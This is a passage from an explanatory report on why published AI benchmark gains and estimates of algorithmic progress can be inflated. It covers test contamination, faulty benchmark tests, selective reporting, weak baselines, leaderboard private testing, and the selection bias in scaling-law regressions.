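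Other researchers doubt both accounts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes a third explanation based on the strength of the starting model. Its supporters argue that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains and that some other models also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) takes the view that Qwen had not seen the problems used for reinforcement learning, but it may still have seen the test. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports experiments with OLMo-2 and suggests that random rewards can help if the starting model can already produce useful behaviour in response to the prompt. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

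The competing explanations have similar implications for estimating gains. Under any of them, most of the 29 points came from something Qwen already had before the training, and little of the gain came from the correct rewards. Results from Qwen alone are also a poor guide to how much a training method would help other models.

### Faulty questions

Errors in a benchmark affect scores differently from leaks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from real software projects and checks each solution with automated tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also found that at least 59.4% of 138 tasks that models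 often failed had tests that reject correct solutions. In September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Faults are probably less common among the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose tasks where they were especially likely. If 16% of tasks reject every correct solution, a model that should score 60% will score about 50%. Other models' scores and the slope of the scaling curve fall in the same proportion, so the compute-equivalent gain, which depends on the ratio of the score difference to the slope, stays about the same. Leaked questions raise only the scores of models trained on them, so they can change the gain considerably.

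The two problems are worse together. A model that has seen the official solution may reproduce arbitrary details that a faulty test requires, and so pass where a correct but different solution fails. Passing such a test may therefore be a sign that the solution was in the training data. Score differences between the best models are especially doubtful, because those models already solve most of the sound tasks.

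### What each remedy leaves unsolved

Benchmark designers can limit these problems in several ways, but most of these methods require new tests. The table shows what remains unsolved for someone working only from published scores.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions | Memorised answers, as long as the questions stay new | Few papers report scores on the fresh version for both the enhanced and the plain model |
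| Generated questions | Memorisation of individual questions | Models can still practise the type of question, and most published gains come from fixed tests |
| Date cut-offs | Leaks before the end of the training data | Developers may not disclose the dates of all their data, and new questions may resemble old ones |
| Private tests | Training on published questions | Readers can't inspect the questions and depend on the owner to test both models |
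| Equal task training | Differences in practice | It requires access to the models and can erase the gain from fine-tuning |

Generating new questions for a test makes it unlikely that a model has already seen them, but a developer can still train it on similar ones. For *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that generate questions for 44 types of task, including arithmetic and Sudoku. They claim that each type has more than 10¹⁵ possible questions, so a training set with 10¹² of them would have less than a one in a thousand chance of containing a given question. For two of the puzzle types, their own examples claim only more than 10¹², which is too few for that guarantee, although a real training set is unlikely to contain so many puzzles of one kind. A model could learn a general method from similar puzzles. Srivastava and colleagues count this as genuine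 learning, but a developer could use it to raise a score without making the model better at much else.

Private test questions may not stay private. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang, Da and colleagues had to send the questions to the companies that run those models. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the questions, but withheld a few problems in case they did. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, so a high GSM1k score from a newer model is weaker evidence than one from 2024.

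If a survey like that of Davidson and colleagues covers fine-tuning on scientific papers, giving the plain model similar training removes part of the effect the survey is meant to measure. Equal task training is a better remedy for comparisons of prompts, tools or model designs, where practice on the task is only a confounder.

Readers who can't run new tests can still work out how much leakage it would take to produce a result. If only the enhanced model saw the questions, and leaks raise its accuracy on them from a to m, an apparent improvement of d points requires a leaked share of:

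L = d / (m − a)

If a model answers 50% of unseen questions and 90% of leaked ones correctly, leakage alone would explain an 8-point improvement if 20% of the test had leaked, and a 29-point improvement if 73% had. A leak of 55%, roughly the share of MATH-500 that Qwen completed word for word, could produce 22 points. A reader can use the test's publication date and any evidence of leakage in the model to judge whether the required share is plausible.

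A comparison is weakest when the test came out after the plain model was trained but before the enhanced model was, because only the enhanced model could have seen the questions. If only the plain model could have seen them and it still scored lower, leakage can't explain the enhanced model's advantage, and the lower bound on the gain holds. The enhanced model may still have had more training on the task.

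## Selective reporting and weak baselines

Researchers decide what to test, how carefully to tune each system and what to publish. Someone who works from papers sees only the results left after those decisions. Four habits can make published gains too large:

- Groups choose benchmarks and metrics on which their technique does well.
- They tune the new technique more carefully than the baseline.
- They are less likely to write up a technique that brought no gain, and conferences are less likely to accept it.
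- They tend to include a larger plain model in the comparison when it makes the technique look good.

Davidson and colleagues named the first and last of these as possible biases in their own survey. The last particularly affects compute-equivalent gains, because they usually can't be calculated from a paper that doesn't include a larger plain model. Suppose that half of all techniques have a true gain of 2 and half have a true gain of 20, and every group has access to a plain model with ten times the compute. If only the groups that beat the larger model report its score, a survey will include only techniques with gains above 10, no matter how many papers it covers.

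### How selection creates a gain

Suppose a technique has no effect, so models with and without it would both score 50% in the long run. A group tests it on several benchmarks of 200 questions each and publishes only the best result. The standard error of each difference is 5 points. The table shows the average result, assuming that a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points and that errors are independent across benchmarks.

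| Benchmarks tried | Average improvement on the best one (points) | Apparent gain | Chance of at least one statistically significant improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 12% |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.3 | 22% |
| 20 | 9.3 | 4.2 | 40% |

Selective reporting inflates the apparent gain from a technique that does work by the same amount. If the true gain were 5 on every benchmark, the best of five results would be a gain of about 12.

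Selective publication has a similar effect. If groups each tested a useless technique on one such benchmark and published only significant improvements, the published improvements would average 11.7 points, which corresponds to a gain of about 6. Only one attempt in 40 would produce a significant improvement, so useless techniques alone are unlikely to explain a whole literature. But techniques with a true gain of 2 would pass the same filter about one time in seven, and their published results would suggest a gain of nearly 7. Machine learning papers often give no confidence intervals, so the real filter may be closer to "any improvement", which would make a true gain of 2 look like about 2.6.

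### Three different gains for InstructGPT

OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human demonstrations, then using reinforcement learning to make its answers score well with a reward model trained to predict human ratings. When people rated the answers, the first step helped more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and the second added more than another 130-fold increase would have. Davidson and colleagues multiplied the two factors to get their figure of 3,900. That is far larger than any size difference in the comparison, where the largest GPT-3 model is about 130 times the size of the smallest.

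The ratings measure almost exactly what the training optimised. The smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3 on three other tests, one about common misconceptions and two about summarising text, which gives a gain of more than 130-fold. On many other language benchmarks, InstructGPT was little or no better than GPT-3.

A company that wants to know whether users will prefer the new model should look at the ratings, but a forecaster interested in general ability should give more weight to the other benchmarks. The whole range is known because OpenAI also published the weak results. If it had reported only the ratings, the survey would have had no other results to compare with the 3,900 figure.

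Other techniques in the survey also have a high gain on one benchmark and much lower ones elsewhere:

| Technique | Highest gain | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | above 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks | about 2 on two others |
| Memory retrieval (the model looks up similar text while it predicts the next word) | 43 on Wikipedia articles | 8 to 17 on web text, almost none on two others |

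The survey's summary gives the highest figure for each technique and notes that the others were lower. For few-shot prompting, "above 26" is the best of three results, so a reader who remembers only that figure misses the two lower ones.

### Improvements that did not add up

A weak baseline can produce a large gain even on a well-chosen benchmark. One technique in the 2023 survey has a model write programming puzzles and solutions, run the solutions to check them, and train on the correct ones. Its gain is above 22 compared with a model that had no such fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, training on checked solutions raised a model's score from 7.5% to 38.2%. Training on unchecked solutions raised it to 21.5%, so almost half of the improvement did not depend on the checking.

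When a whole field uses weak baselines, its papers can keep reporting improvements even if the field makes little progress, as research on search engines shows. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected results published between 1998 and 2008 on standard document collections from TREC, a series of search evaluations. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, many statistically significant, yet scores on the main task, finding documents relevant to a new query, showed little sign of rising over the decade. The baselines were often worse than the median system in the original TREC evaluation.

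Their workshop paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (2009), reports that the survey covered 108 papers, which used 83 different test collections, so few results were directly comparable. On one collection, a free search engine called Terrier beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. But scores kept improving on a different task, finding the key pages on a topic, so the survey could detect progress where it occurred.

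Search methods may have been close to their limit on the main task, which would explain the flat scores but not why so many papers reported gains. Anyone who added up those gains would have concluded that search engines were improving steadily. Nine years later, Lin (2018) complained that search researchers still compared their results with cherry-picked baselines. In language processing, by contrast, papers tended to carry forward a table of earlier results and add their own.

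A method's measured gain also depends on the underlying system. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026) retested ten methods that use a language model to rewrite search queries. Improvements on keyword search did not consistently carry over to search systems based on learned representations, and the ranking of the methods changed.

### Better networks, better tuning

Metric learning trains a model to place similar images close together, so that users can search for pictures of the same bird or car. Papers in this field had claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) concluded that the real improvements were "marginal at best".

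"A Metric Learning Reality Check" found several causes of overstated gains in metric learning papers. One widely cited paper from 2017 used a newer image network, ResNet50, while its competitors had used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already scored 48.7% on a set of bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet. On cars, the scores were 43.5% and 33.9%. Another paper never mentioned a setting in its code that added 2 points to its score on the bird photographs. Most groups also checked the test score repeatedly during training and reported the highest value.

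Musgrave and colleagues then gave the methods the same network and training procedure and tuned each one without looking at the test data. Most performed about equally well, although the published scores had shown a clear upward trend. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook that reproduces their charts, points out that even the contrastive loss, the old method that later ones built on, was comparable to the rest.

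### A recent check with mixed results

Later work does not always find that the gains disappear. In *Big Claims, Small Margins*, Podstawski (2026) examined methods that use language models to classify items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. He took 24 tasks from three recent studies and tuned several baselines that need little compute on the same data. One of them, Correct & Smooth, first predicts labels from the words in each item, then adjusts those predictions using the known labels of neighbouring items.

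Podstawski's single fixed baseline came within 3 points of the best published language-model result, or beat it, on 15 of the 24 tasks. The median shortfall was 2.3 points. The published result was significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks where he could test the difference, and significantly worse on one. He compared the baseline with the best of several language-model methods on each task, which favours the language models. Even so, their gains of about 10 points on one dataset, drawn from Reddit, are hard to dismiss.

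He also read code released by research groups and found that some had chosen settings by test score, as in metric learning. He reconstructed this procedure for three simpler models, and it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points on average and 0.9 at most. Different settings of one model tend to get the same questions right, so choosing among them raises the score less than choosing among unrelated benchmarks. The effect could be larger elsewhere.

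Copied baselines were another problem. In the checked section of one table, all 32 baseline scores were identical to those in an earlier paper, and no attribution was found. Two papers reported scores of 94.2% and 81.8% for the same method on the same data split, probably because they used different configurations. Copying the lower score instead of the higher one would add about 12 points to a new method's apparent improvement.

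### Low starting scores in reinforcement learning papers

In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. In most of them, the original model's score was well below the one its developer or an independent group had measured. In several cases the trained model scored lower than the original had in those other tests. The researchers suspected that the low scores came from poor prompts, unsuitable temperatures, low output limits and scripts that failed to recognise correct answers.

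One of the seven was *Spurious Rewards*, in which random rewards improved a Qwen model. It reported a score of about 49% on MATH-500 before training, while Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% and two other papers about 64%. The table shows how much the choice of starting score matters, again using a slope of 15 points.

| Reward | Score after training | Improvement from 49% | Improvement from 64.3% |
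|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | about 78% | 29 points, or a gain of 87 | 14 points, or a gain of 8 |
| Random | about 70% | 21 points, or a gain of 27 | 6 points, or a gain of 2.6 |

The last column compares scores from different test set-ups, so it may understate the gain from training. A LessWrong reader of *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* objected that a better set-up might also raise the trained model's score by 15 points and leave the improvement unchanged. The three researchers agreed that they should ideally have retested every model in the same way, but as far as they knew, the groups had not released the trained models. The reader concluded that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims, which is a weaker criticism than saying the claims were false.

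The true improvement is probably between the two columns. Training partly taught the model to handle the test format, so a better set-up should help the original model more than the trained one.

### Private tests before release

Developers can also choose which model to publish. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many versions privately and released only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it launched Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

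To measure the effect of chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. They also simulated the benefit of private testing, but the results in their paper are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20.

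Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that the simulation was unrelated to its real data because the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. After 50 tests with 3,000 votes, Arena's own simulation showed an advantage of about 11 points, which would shrink as new votes came in. Arena also said that all developers could test privately under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that the identical copies' scores were within their margins of error.

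Arena is right about the margins, but a developer can exploit chance differences. The 95% intervals for the identical copies were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that error, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes. This advantage is small, but it can move a model past several close competitors.

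In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's operators distinguish this luck from choosing a version that really is better, and argue that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. New votes after release remove the luck, but they don't show whether the chosen version is better at anything except pleasing Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that this result doesn't carry over directly to the leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge.

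The programmer Simon Willison thought the operators' first reply missed the main point, that the scores of the rejected versions stay unpublished. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) still allows developers to test several versions, but marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough votes after its release. Anyone estimating a gain from this leaderboard should wait for the later score.

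### Results that never reach a paper

The evidence on unpublished failures is mostly indirect. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations for fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat conventional methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. The reviewers concluded that researchers almost never publish results in which machine learning does worse.

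The same paper cites a finding from psychology that 96% of results in ordinary papers supported the hypothesis, but only 44% did in registered reports, which journals agree to publish before the results are known. Selective publication may not explain the whole difference, because psychologists may use registered reports for riskier hypotheses. Machine learning also may not have this problem to the same degree.

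*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) tested for a related bias and found no sign of it. Across 1,122 published cases in which an AI method could replace an older one, papers were about as likely to give figures for computing cost when the AI method won as when it did not (p = 0.81). This is mildly reassuring about what researchers include in a paper, but it can't show how many papers they never wrote.

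### What a reader can do

The most useful step is to look up the baseline model in other papers and take its highest score from a comparable test. If the enhanced model still scores higher, the gain is more believable. The comparison may mix two test set-ups, so the result is a cautious estimate rather than an exact correction. For *Spurious Rewards*, a reader could report gains of 8 and 87 and explain the difference.

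Third-party results are preferable because a group that did not invent the technique has less reason to favour it. The group should have tuned both systems and published its method. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns about evaluators who keep parts of their testing private, since outsiders can't check their work. Third parties can also have their own interests, as the dispute over Chatbot Arena shows.

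A survey should record every benchmark in each paper, including those that show no gain and those for which the gain can't be calculated. For few-shot prompting, the three benchmarks above give a median of about 2 and a maximum above 26. *MetaLead* (2026) points out that existing leaderboard datasets keep only the best results, so a surveyor has to go back to the papers for the rest. Where many papers use the same test, plotting the absolute scores by year will show whether the reported improvements accumulate.

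None of this recovers the results of unpublished failed experiments, or the score a poorly tuned baseline would have reached with proper tuning. If a group leaves out a comparison with a larger plain model because its technique lost, its paper looks the same as one from a group that could not afford to run the comparison.

Medical researchers often look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly around the average, and a gap on the unfavourable side suggests that some are missing. The method needs a measured effect from each study, as *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) explains, and an estimate of its error. Many compute-equivalent gains are only lower bounds and have neither. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026), a review of models that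 analyse satellite images, adds that real differences between studies can also make the plot uneven. Its researchers suspected that many studies had reported only their best model, but could not check.

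## Estimating the rate of progress from many published models

Researchers mainly use two methods to estimate a yearly rate of software progress from published models. They can choose a score and track the least training compute that any model has needed to reach it. Or they can fit one equation to all the models, with terms for the resources used in training and for the passage of time.

### The least compute for a fixed score

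In OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown applied the first method to image classifiers. They re-implemented 15 popular models and found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. It had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7× per year.

The method makes no assumption about the shape of the scaling curve, but the result depends heavily on the chosen score. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the pace Hernandez and Brown estimated could vary by about a factor of ten, depending on whether the threshold is easy or difficult. An invented example shows why. Suppose a new design appears five years after an old one, and their scores are as follows:

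| Training compute | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 50% | 60% |
| 10 units | 60% | 72% |
| 100 units | 65% | 80% |
| 1,000 units | 67% | 85% |

At a threshold of 60%, the new design needs a tenth as much compute as the old one, which implies a rate of 1.6× per year. At 67%, the old design needs 1,000 units and the new one about 4, so the rate is 3× per year. At 70%, the old design may never reach the threshold with any amount of compute, in which case the rate has no upper limit. Nearly flat curves caused the same problem for Minerva, where they produced a gain of 1,700.

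The method gave similarly unstable results for language models. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) looked for later models that performed about as well as Megatron-LM, GPT-2 or Gopher. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, compared with 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher. The halving time for Megatron-LM was 2.5 times that for GPT-2, even though the ranges of prediction error that counted as a match overlapped (2.87 to 3.06 for Megatron-LM and 2.79 to 2.93 for GPT-2).

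Short intervals between models can also distort the estimated rate of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that fivefold reduction would become 5¹², or roughly 240 million-fold. The gap arose because the two companies differed in how efficiently they trained their models.

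### A scaling law with a time trend

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a threshold by fitting one equation to over a hundred published image classifiers. They estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed every 9 months. The 95% interval is 4 to 25 months, which includes the earlier figure of 16 months. They left out re-implementations of old models partly because newer software may make the old methods look better than they were.

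Ho and colleagues adapted this approach to the initial training of language models. They started from the scaling law in the Chinchilla paper, which predicts a model's error from its size and its training data, and let both resources become more effective each year:

L = E + A / (N × e^(g_N × t))^α + B / (D × e^(g_D × t))^β

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | Loss: the model's average error in predicting each token of a test text |
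| E | The loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data |
| N, D | The number of parameters and the number of tokens in the training data |
| A, B | The size of the errors caused by a limited model and by limited data |
| α, β | How quickly those errors shrink as the model or the data grows |
| t | Years between a reference date and the model's publication |
| g_N, g_D | The yearly growth in the effectiveness of parameters and of data |

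A model published later therefore behaves as if it had more parameters (N) and more data (D) than it does. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates, g_N and g_D, add. The compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years.

The published coefficients imply that g_N is about 0.06 and g_D about 0.90, so nearly all the progress appears as better use of data. The individual estimates are unreliable, however, because raising one and lowering the other fits the observations almost as well. Their sum is more certain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, a rate of about 2.7× per year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (6.3× to 1.8× per year).

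The team collected over 400 models from around 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 had all the necessary information. To prevent a few large papers from dominating, the team kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more. All the models had scores on at least one of three standard text collections: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. The researchers compared around 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. In the version they chose, A and B differ between the three collections, while the exponents and growth rates are shared. They dropped E because they could not estimate it well.

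### Differences between evaluations

Papers usually report perplexity, which is e^L, and groups measure it in different ways. Ho and colleagues excluded non-standard evaluations but often lacked the details to check whether the rest were comparable. They cite evidence on how much some of the differences matter:

| Difference | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|
| Splitting text into parts of words instead of whole words | about 30% lower in one older model |
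| Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data | 8.27 down to 5.59 in one model |
| Reversing quirks in how WikiText-103 splits its text into words | about 10% lower |
| Moving through the test text in larger steps, so the model often has less context | about 10% higher |

They concluded that such differences do not seriously undermine their results, since a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10% and average evaluation practice is unlikely to change that much in a year. The argument is weaker for changes that build up over time. If the whole field had gradually lowered perplexity by 30% by switching to parts of words, that would equal more than three years of measured progress, or nearly a third of the total over 11 years. But the halving time changed only slightly, to 8.0 months, when the team added a term for vocabulary size, so this switch probably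 had little effect.

Context length is a bigger concern because later models can use more of the preceding text when they predict the next word. The team roughly estimates that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10 to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Whether it is an error to count this gain as algorithmic progress depends on how the term is defined, because developers needed better algorithms to make long contexts practical.

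### Where the figure of 22,000 comes from

Ho and colleagues extrapolated that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. This is the paper's best-known number. The compute actually used grew about a million-fold over the same period, so "effective compute" grew about 22 billion-fold.

Small differences in the halving time greatly change the total gain over about nine years. The 22,000 figure appears to be based on a halving time of 7.8 months (the median across the ten best versions of the equation) and a period of slightly more than nine years. The table shows the total gain over exactly nine years.

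| Halving time | Rate per year | Total gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months (lower end of the main interval) | 6.3× | about 17 million |
| 7.8 months (ten best versions) | 2.9× | about 15,000 |
| 8.4 months (preferred version) | 2.7× | about 7,400 |
| 14.3 months (upper end of the main interval) | 1.8× | about 190 |

Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. No comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×, but they would not expect one, because early researchers probably did not train their models with enormous amounts of compute. The equation also does not account for scale dependence, so the figure does not mean that a developer could match a large 2014-style model with 1/22,000 of its compute. Other researchers have since tested the figure experimentally.

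### How the choice of compute can bias the estimate

The equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in a given year, but some are ahead of others. Developers also usually test their algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much compute to spend on a large run. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can seriously distort the estimated rate. The regression has no measure of the quality of each developer's algorithms, so if that quality is related to the amount of compute, the regression attributes part of the algorithms' effect to compute.

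The direction of the error follows from a simplified version of the equation. Suppose the model is so large that only the data limits it, and E is zero. Taking logarithms gives:

ln L = ln B − β × (ln D + g × t + ε)

Here g is the true yearly rate of progress, and ε is how far a developer's algorithms are ahead of or behind the average for that year. The researcher knows D and t but not ε. Suppose that training datasets grow at an average rate h, and that a developer with more data than usual for the year also tends to have better algorithms:

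ε = c × (ln D − h × t)

Random differences and a constant make no difference to the result, so they are left out here. If c is negative, developers with more data tend to have worse algorithms. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

ln L = ln B − β(1 + c) × ln D − β(g − c × h) × t

The regression estimates the coefficients of ln D and t. Dividing the second by the first gives its estimate of g:

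estimated g = (g − c × h) / (1 + c)

The error is the estimate minus the true g:

error = −c × (g + h) / (1 + c)

As long as algorithms improve, datasets grow and c is above −1, the error in the estimated rate of progress has the opposite sign to c. When c is positive, better algorithms go with more data, so the regression overestimates the effect of data and underestimates progress. When c is negative, better algorithms go with less data, so the regression underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

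Whitfill thinks dataset size and algorithm quality could be positively or negatively correlated. A company with excellent engineers may have both the largest dataset and the best algorithms. But a company with much better algorithms than its rivals may be able to release the leading model without a huge dataset, and would then have little reason to collect one.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated results using the actual dataset sizes and publication dates from Ho and colleagues. He set the true rate at 45% per year, about half what they had found, and varied the correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality.

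| Correlation between data and algorithm quality | Estimated rate per year | Time for progress to halve the data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | about 50 months |
| none | 45% (the true rate) | about 18 months |
| −0.5 | 93% | about 9 months |

The rates are continuous, so 45% means a g of 0.45. Whitfill warns against taking the exact results seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much algorithms vary between developers. But in the simulation, a moderate correlation is enough to double the estimated rate or cut it by more than half. Collecting more models would not help, because the error comes from how developers choose their compute.

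### Does the rate need to fall ninefold?

Whitfill also examined the exponent β, which measures how quickly the loss falls as data grows, for evidence of the error's direction. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' regression gives 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the time coefficient divided by β, so if only β is wrong, the estimate is about nine times too high.

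A ninefold correction is hard to accept literally. It would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, for a total gain of less than 3× over nine years. But Ho and colleagues calculate that the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data would by itself save about 4× for a model as large as PaLM.

Selection can't easily explain the whole difference between the exponents either. In the simplified equation, the estimated exponent is β(1 + c), so reducing it from 0.37 to 0.04 requires a c of about −0.89. The ninefold calculation leaves the time coefficient unchanged, but selection that strong would also inflate it. With Ho and colleagues' estimate of 0.036 for that coefficient, true progress would be positive only if training datasets had grown by less than about 12% per year. They grew far faster, so the formula, taken at face value, would mean that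 algorithms had been getting worse. Something else must therefore explain at least part of the difference.

Ho and colleagues had also noticed the low exponent and offered another explanation. About 80% of their models with known compute took between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP to train. Over much of that range, scaling laws with high and low exponents predict similar losses, so it is hard to tell from the data which is right. They advise against using their exponents to decide how to scale a model.

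A third possibility is that the equation omits E, the part of the loss that can never be removed. If such a part exists, total loss falls more slowly than the reducible part, and fitting an equation without E gives exponents that are too low. Ho and colleagues gave this little weight because the exponents barely changed when they put E back. But that fit estimated E at about zero, so it can't show what the exponents would be if E were large.

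Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass argument and acknowledges that the exponents could differ for many reasons. His general objection is stronger than this figure, and it applies to almost every attempt to infer progress from published models. He suggests randomly assigning compute or algorithms in experiments, or finding something that changes how much compute developers use without affecting their algorithms. An unexpected delay in chip deliveries might qualify.

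### Joining benchmarks through shared models

Ho and colleagues could cover more than a decade because researchers kept reporting perplexity on the same texts. Most benchmarks have a much shorter useful life. Early models score near zero, later ones near 100%, and neither result reveals much about differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also led by Ho, deals with this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale:

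score = σ(s × (a − d))

Here a is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Models tested on more than one benchmark provide the links. Suppose s is 1 for both an old test and a new one. Model X scores 50% on the old test, model Y scores 88% on the old test and 12% on the new one, and model Z scores 50% on the new test. Y is then 2 units above X, and Z is 2 units above Y, so Z is 4 units above X even though X and Z were never given the same test.

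The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since these would be poorly linked to the rest. Many of the scores came from outside sources that did not test all models in the same way. Where a model had several scores from different set-ups, the researchers kept the highest. The method does not correct errors in the benchmark scores it combines.

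A single number for ability also hides differences between kinds of task. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests how well a model can guess where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

To turn ability into a rate of progress, the researchers assumed that it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. They estimated the slope k within families of models that share the same training methods and data, then measured how much ability had risen each year beyond what the extra compute explained. This largely avoids Whitfill's problem, since algorithms do not vary within a family. But only three families had enough data, with four models each:

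| Family used for the slope | k | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

The average slope gives a central estimate of about 6× per year. The range is wide, from 1× to 50×, largely because k is uncertain. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

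They also analysed the abilities in other ways. The next table compares the results, including the rate of 9× for the models with the best algorithms.

| Method | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from LLaMA families, most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Slope from LLaMA families, best algorithms | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Slope from all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
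| Slope from all models, best algorithms | 3.5× | 2.6× to 4.8× |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Least compute for a fixed ability | about 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |

The rates based on a slope from all models are probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting a line without the date attributes the gains from both to compute. The regression on compute and date addresses this, but the two rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and Whitfill's objection applies to it. Its results imply a k of about 0.12, lower than the LLaMA average of 0.168. We would expect a lower k if developers with weaker algorithms made up for them with more compute, though LLaMA 3.1 has the same low slope without any such selection.

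The narrowest range, from 2.6× to 4.8×, comes from a method with a known bias. Such an interval covers only random error, so it can be narrow even if the method's assumptions are wrong.

### Catching up with earlier models

The fixed-score method directly estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a level of ability falls after one developer reaches it. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, estimated this rate for models released from 2023 to 2025. He set thresholds from 5 to 65 points on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis calculates by averaging scores on ten benchmarks. For each threshold, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model.

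The median across thresholds was 16× per year. An average that gave more weight to the thresholds the researcher trusted most was about 60×. Results for individual thresholds ranged from about 2× at 50 to 30,000× at 45. The line for 45 starts with Grok 3, and outside estimates suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. Without Grok 3, the rate at that threshold was still about 3,000×. The researcher's overall estimate was 20× per year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

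The method is also sensitive to errors in the compute estimates. It counts only the model that used the least compute, so a single estimate that is far too low can set the record. Before the researcher corrected several mistaken entries, his result was about 200×.

A critic initially argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model had driven the result, but withdrew the point after a new calculation without them. The average fell from about 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. Three other objections remained:

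- Developers may have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks.
- Later models have had more opportunity to see the test questions in training.
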